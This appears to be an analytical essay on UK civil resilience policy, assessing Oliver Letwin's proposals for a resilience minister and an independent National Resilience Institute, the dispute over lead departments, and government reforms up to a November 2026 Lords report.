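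Stored gas would do more to prevent a blackout than to help people through one. It can keep power stations running in a cold, windless week when imports fall short. But once the grid has failed, most home boilers stop too, because their pumps and controls need electricity. Gas-fired stations would still need fuel to help restart the grid, so NESO includes gas terminals among the critical sites in its regional plans. Even with plenty of gas in store, the urgent problem could be getting electricity to a terminal.

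Letwin shares some responsibility for the weaknesses he describes. In the *New Statesman*, Williams criticised the record of Letwin's governments, citing foreign ownership and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. On a visit to Imperial College London in 2013, Letwin had praised a planned research partnership with Huawei as "exactly what the government wants to see". This evidence is fairly weak, because a research partnership doesn't put equipment into a telephone network, and a foreign owner may maintain a power line as well as a British owner would.

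In 2013 the coalition decided not to subsidise new gas storage, four years before the Rough storage site closed. In 2015 Cameron's government signed the contracts to move the emergency services from their own radio network to a commercial one. Letwin was a minister both times, and by his own account he was worried about gas reserves and emergency communications during his last years in office. He may well have argued against these decisions in private, but they went ahead even though he was the minister responsible for resilience.

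## Who in government should be responsible

Somebody in government has to pay for whatever Britain keeps in reserve, check it and defend the cost. Letwin uses his "doctrines of delay" to explain why ministers tend to leave this to their successors. In his 2023 statement, he traced the problem to democracy. Voters take an interest in preparations after a disaster, but beforehand "the wasp in the room attracts more attention than the Lion outside". He doesn't expect elections to correct this, so he wants permanent institutions that would push every government to prepare.

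When Letwin began his reviews in 2012, pandemic influenza ranked highest for both likelihood and impact on the government's risk chart. He asked officials whether to start there. They said it wasn't worth his time, because the Department of Health was unusually well prepared and was planning a major exercise. A junior minister, Chloe Smith, met the department to go over its plans. Letwin also checked from time to time with the chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer, who thought Britain was as ready for an influenza pandemic as any country. "I did not have the wit to ask, 'Need it necessarily be flu?'" he told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee in 2021. According to Letwin, none of the scientists and doctors involved had asked either.

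Letwin now thinks that a review of his own would have done little for influenza planning but might have led him to ask about other respiratory diseases. That is plausible, though easy to say in hindsight. The episode weakens the case for a more powerful minister, because Letwin was senior, curious and close to the prime minister, and he still accepted the reassurance. Officials had given the risk of a pandemic more attention than almost any other risk, but they had prepared for the wrong disease.

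### How Letwin's answer changed

In 2020, when the book came out, Letwin wanted one person to be responsible for resilience, with a small team of experts.

By June 2021 Letwin had changed his mind. He told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that "neither a Minister nor a ministry will ever solve this problem". He argued that a resilience minister would be short of money for the same reasons as everyone else, and would never have the rank to make the chancellor and the prime minister pay for something that hadn't happened. He wanted an independent body, set up by law, that would tell Parliament every year where the gaps were and get the media interested in them. It would not take decisions itself.

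Letwin wanted a body for resilience modelled on the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates at the Bank of England, and the Climate Change Committee, which advises on cutting emissions. He said chancellors had always known it was wrong to set interest rates to win elections, but could not resist doing it until somebody else took over the job. He thought the best time to create the new body was straight after Covid, before politicians lost interest.

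He also wanted to replace the lead government department with a "lead Secretary of State". Lord Browne, a committee member and former defence secretary, had asked how to get the Department for Education to plan for closing every school in a pandemic when another department was responsible for that risk. Letwin replied that a "lead department" might mean only a deputy director who spent a tenth of their time on it. He would name the secretary of state personally and have the Cabinet Office support a committee of colleagues under that minister. He suspected that no civil risks were handled this way in his time. The prime minister could make the change immediately, though Letwin admitted it wouldn't produce any money. Secretaries of state were already formally accountable for these plans, so the benefit would depend on whether they spent more time on them.

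In his April 2023 statement to the Covid inquiry, Letwin proposed a full-time resilience minister of Cabinet rank after all, in addition to the independent body, which he now called the National Resilience Institute. He also welcomed the government's plan for a head of resilience, who he understood would rank equally with the National Security Adviser. The minister would work with that official to make departments carry out the decisions of a committee of senior ministers. Letwin argued that a minister with no other job would need to show results, and so would have a reason to win arguments in Whitehall.

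This explains why he wanted a minister, but he doesn't mention that he had rejected the idea two years earlier, or answer his own objection about money. The two positions could be compatible if the Institute created the pressure and the minister turned it into action, but Letwin doesn't say this. A minister without a large budget would still have to persuade the Treasury, which Letwin himself had tried to do for years. A full-time minister might do better if Letwin failed because he had too many other duties, but not much better if nobody can win that argument before a disaster. His evidence gives some support to both explanations.

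### The National Resilience Institute

Letwin modelled the Institute closely on the Climate Change Committee. Parliament would create it through a National Resilience Act. A group of secretaries of state would appoint a chair and about a dozen directors for five-year terms, and the board would hire around 35 staff. Departments and devolved governments would fund it with about £4m a year. The Institute would look for new risks, judge how well Britain had prepared for them, and recommend how to fill the gaps. It would report to Parliament and have no power over planning or emergency response.

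The Institute would also contain a red team, a group whose only job is to challenge other people's assumptions. The team would question the choice of risks on the National Risk Register, the plans for dealing with them, and the lessons officials drew from exercises and past emergencies. If the government refused to create an Institute, Letwin would accept a red team inside the Cabinet Office. Its members would have to report to a senior official outside the resilience directorate, so that challenging their colleagues would help their careers.

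The Institute would be able to question any official and see any official paper, including secret ones, so its directors and relevant staff would need the highest security clearance. Letwin compares this with the access of the judicial commissioners who oversee surveillance under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. He expects that officials would otherwise cite national security to withhold papers from critics who irritate them.

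Letwin's proposed staff and budget look small for the Institute's work. Each employee would have to cover nearly four of the roughly 130 risks in the 2019 assessment. A budget of £4m comes to about £114,000 per employee, which would also have to pay for the directors, the offices and the cost-benefit research he wanted in 2021. The Institute could probably manage if it concentrated on the five to ten kinds of whole-system emergency that worry him most.

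Secrecy is a harder problem. Letwin told the Lords that the media were the only weapon that ever affected politicians, but the Institute couldn't publish much of its most alarming evidence. O'Donnell said in the same session that when an exercise exposes a serious gap, the government can't announce it before fixing it. The Institute might brief a parliamentary committee in private and publish after a deadline, but Letwin doesn't propose this.

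The Institute would also differ from the Climate Change Committee, which can measure each government against legally binding limits on emissions. Resilience has no equivalent figure, so ministers could ignore the Institute's advice. Parliament could set narrower targets, like the existing deadlines for restarting the grid. It might specify how long a hospital must run without outside power, or how quickly a council must be able to reach every vulnerable person when the telephones are down. Including a few such targets in the Act would make Letwin's proposal much stronger.

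Letwin also relied on cross-party support. He had been the Conservative environment spokesman before the Climate Change Act of 2008, and he recalled agreeing on the idea with his Labour counterpart, David Miliband. In 2021 he thought the consensus had more or less held. But in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Act, so a body set up by law may be less permanent than he hoped.

### Responsibility, audit and political will

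Lord O'Donnell and Dame Margaret Beckett both supported an outside body when they gave evidence with Letwin in 2021, but they had different priorities.

O'Donnell said that what he most wanted within government was to know who was in charge. Whether that was a department or a Cabinet Office minister mattered less to him. His main recommendation was that every regulated body running critical infrastructure, public or private, should have to publish an audited plan for keeping its service going. This requirement would apply to the companies that own most of the equipment, whereas Letwin's Institute could only advise them. Publishing a whole plan might help an attacker, but an auditor could publish a verdict and keep the details private.

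Beckett doubted that new structures made much difference without political will. Her example was the government's strategy for biological threats, which a sub-committee of the National Security Council was supposed to supervise. As far as she could see, it never met. Her own case for an outside body was less high-minded than Letwin's. She said she was trying "to appeal to the worst in human nature" and argued that a prime minister might support such a body to shift responsibility for awkward long-term problems onto it.

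Letwin complained in the same session that the National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee looked at failures only after they had happened. The auditors' 2026 report on space weather did some of what he wanted, because it examined preparations for a disaster that hasn't occurred. The auditors already have legal access to government papers and the attention of Parliament, so more work of this kind might achieve part of Letwin's aim without a new institution. But they usually judge how well a department carries out its policy, so they might not tell ministers that the policy itself prepares for the wrong threat, such as the wrong disease.

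### The dispute over lead departments

In her 2024 report for the Covid inquiry, Baroness Hallett went further and recommended that the government abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies. The Cabinet Office would lead preparations for them, monitor other departments and help to fix problems. A single committee of senior ministers would oversee the work. She also recommended an independent statutory body, similar to Letwin's Institute, to advise governments and assess their plans.

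A national blackout shows why she might be right. The energy department understands the grid, but most of the deaths might happen in hospitals, care homes and private houses, which are the responsibility of other departments and of councils.

The government gave the Cabinet Office a larger role but kept the lead departments. In the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Roger Hargreaves said that the lead department model worked really well but had needed adjusting after Covid, so the Cabinet Office now had "co-ownership". Dame Angela Eagle, then Security Minister, argued that the people who know a sector and its companies are the best people to plan for its emergencies, and that a separate national organisation would have to prepare for everything without that knowledge. Hargreaves added that, with such an organisation, people might treat resilience as a distinct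 task when it should be part of all their work.

These are good reasons for leaving the energy department in charge of restarting the grid. They are weaker against Hallett's view that the Cabinet Office should take over only when the effects spread far beyond one sector. Shared ownership is also hard to reconcile with O'Donnell's wish for one person in charge, because each owner could blame the other for a bad plan.

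New guidance may reduce the confusion. The Cabinet Office's 79-page *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) sets out what lead departments should do and how others should support them. Every department is responsible for the effects within its own sector, and the Cabinet Office leads in "whole-of-system catastrophic emergencies". This answers Browne's question about schools better than Letwin could in 2021. But one purpose of the guidance is to help departments assess themselves, so a department that has neglected its plans might also be the one judging them.

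### What the government has changed since 2022

The Lords committee that heard Letwin in 2021 later published its own report. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers said they agreed with the "spirit" of the report. That December they issued the Resilience Framework, in which they promised the head of resilience, a Resilience Directorate, a new sub-committee of the National Security Council and an annual statement to Parliament. Letwin called the framework admirable.

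The Lords debated these plans in January 2023. A minister said the government was also strengthening the lead-department model. In the Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Lord Browne welcomed the new posts but asked whether ministers had considered an independent body like the Climate Change Committee.

The government had by then split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat into the Resilience Directorate, which worked on long-term preparation, and the COBR Unit, which managed crises. Letwin presumed in 2023 that the two would stay separate, but in 2025 the government merged them into a COBR Directorate. The Cabinet Office describes this as a move towards practical delivery. People who have just handled an emergency may well write better plans for the next one, but urgent work could take over, as Letwin suspects happened to his team watching for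 foreign diseases. In the year after July 2025, the government used COBR or similar arrangements for several storms, two terrorist attacks, an outbreak of hantavirus on a ship and the conflict in the Middle East.

The transcript of the Lords evidence of 16 July 2026 still lists Hargreaves as director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, but a Cabinet Office report published two days earlier names the COBR Directorate as the unit responsible for resilience. The title in the transcript is probably out of date, and there is no other sign that the Secretariat has returned.

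| Proposal | Supporters | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time Cabinet minister | Letwin in 2023, Lords committee in 2026 | Not adopted. In July 2026 the Security Minister also covered crime and terrorism. |
| Head of resilience | 2022 Resilience Framework | Promised in 2022. The Lords committee now wants an official at the top civil service rank. |
| Cabinet Office to replace lead departments in whole-system emergencies | Hallett | Partly adopted after the inquiry. The 2025 Action Plan kept lead departments. |
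| Independent statutory adviser | Letwin, Hallett | Not adopted. The 2026 report describes expert panels run by the Cabinet Office. |
| Red team | Letwin, O'Donnell, Hallett | Partly adopted. A team challenged the government's 2026 assessment of its own readiness. |

The panels are meant to examine plans for the most serious whole-system emergencies. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025 and has promised a full programme. Its red team covered 23 emergency response capabilities. Both improve on what existed in Letwin's time, but neither is independent in the way he wanted. The Cabinet Office chooses which plans the panels examine, including those it leads on itself. The red team tested how ready the government was for scenarios it had already chosen, whereas Letwin's would also ask whether those were the right scenarios.

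### The Lords report of November 2026

A different House of Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, returned to the question in *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026. It recommends a Cabinet minister solely responsible for resilience and an annual statement to Parliament by the prime minister. A Chief Resilience Officer would support the minister and hold the rank of permanent secretary, the same as the civil servant who runs a department. Five people already have the title of Chief Resilience Officer, but they work with local resilience forums. Each department would also have a Head of Preparedness.

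The House of Lords National Resilience Committee was not convinced that the existing structures could coordinate the work well enough. It wants the new minister to lead a resilience sub-committee of the National Security Council. Such a sub-committee already exists, and Eagle said that the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister convened the government's resilience meetings. The main change would therefore be to give the work to a minister with no other job.

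Eagle had argued against this in July. She told the National Resilience Committee that having the National Crime Agency and the response to terrorism in her post, as well as resilience, helped her to see how risks were connected. She has a point, since a hostile state might cause the blackout. But crime and terrorism constantly produce urgent business, which takes priority according to the first of Letwin's doctrines. A minister with both jobs would find it hard to keep asking about petrol for care workers.

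A full-time post wouldn't help much if its holders kept changing. O'Donnell recalled a period with nine pensions ministers in five years. Eagle was new to her job when she gave evidence in July. By 22 October a different minister, Dan Jarvis, was helping to launch the government's advice to households (Cabinet Office, *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared*, 2026). A Chief Resilience Officer might provide some continuity if officials stayed longer than ministers.

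The National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) also calls for a single national strategy and a firm legal basis for local resilience forums. Hargreaves had resisted giving the forums a legal basis, saying that their members already have legal duties and would pass them on to a new body.

The committee's summary does not recommend an independent institute of the kind Letwin and Hallett want, but it asks the government to publish regular results against seven NATO commitments on civil preparedness, which Britain accepted in 2016. Parliament could use these results to measure preparedness, though the government would still be reporting on itself. Judging by Letwin's experience with influenza, independent challenge is the more serious omission, because a dedicated minister could receive the same reassurance he did and believe it.

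Governments normally reply to Lords committees within two months, so an answer is due by mid-January 2027. The Cabinet Office published its new guidance for lead departments ten days after the committee's report. It did not present the guidance as a reply, but ministers evidently mean to keep the model for now. A review of the Civil Contingencies Act, due in 2027, will give them an opportunity to change the law. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2026) asked for evidence for the review by 5 October.
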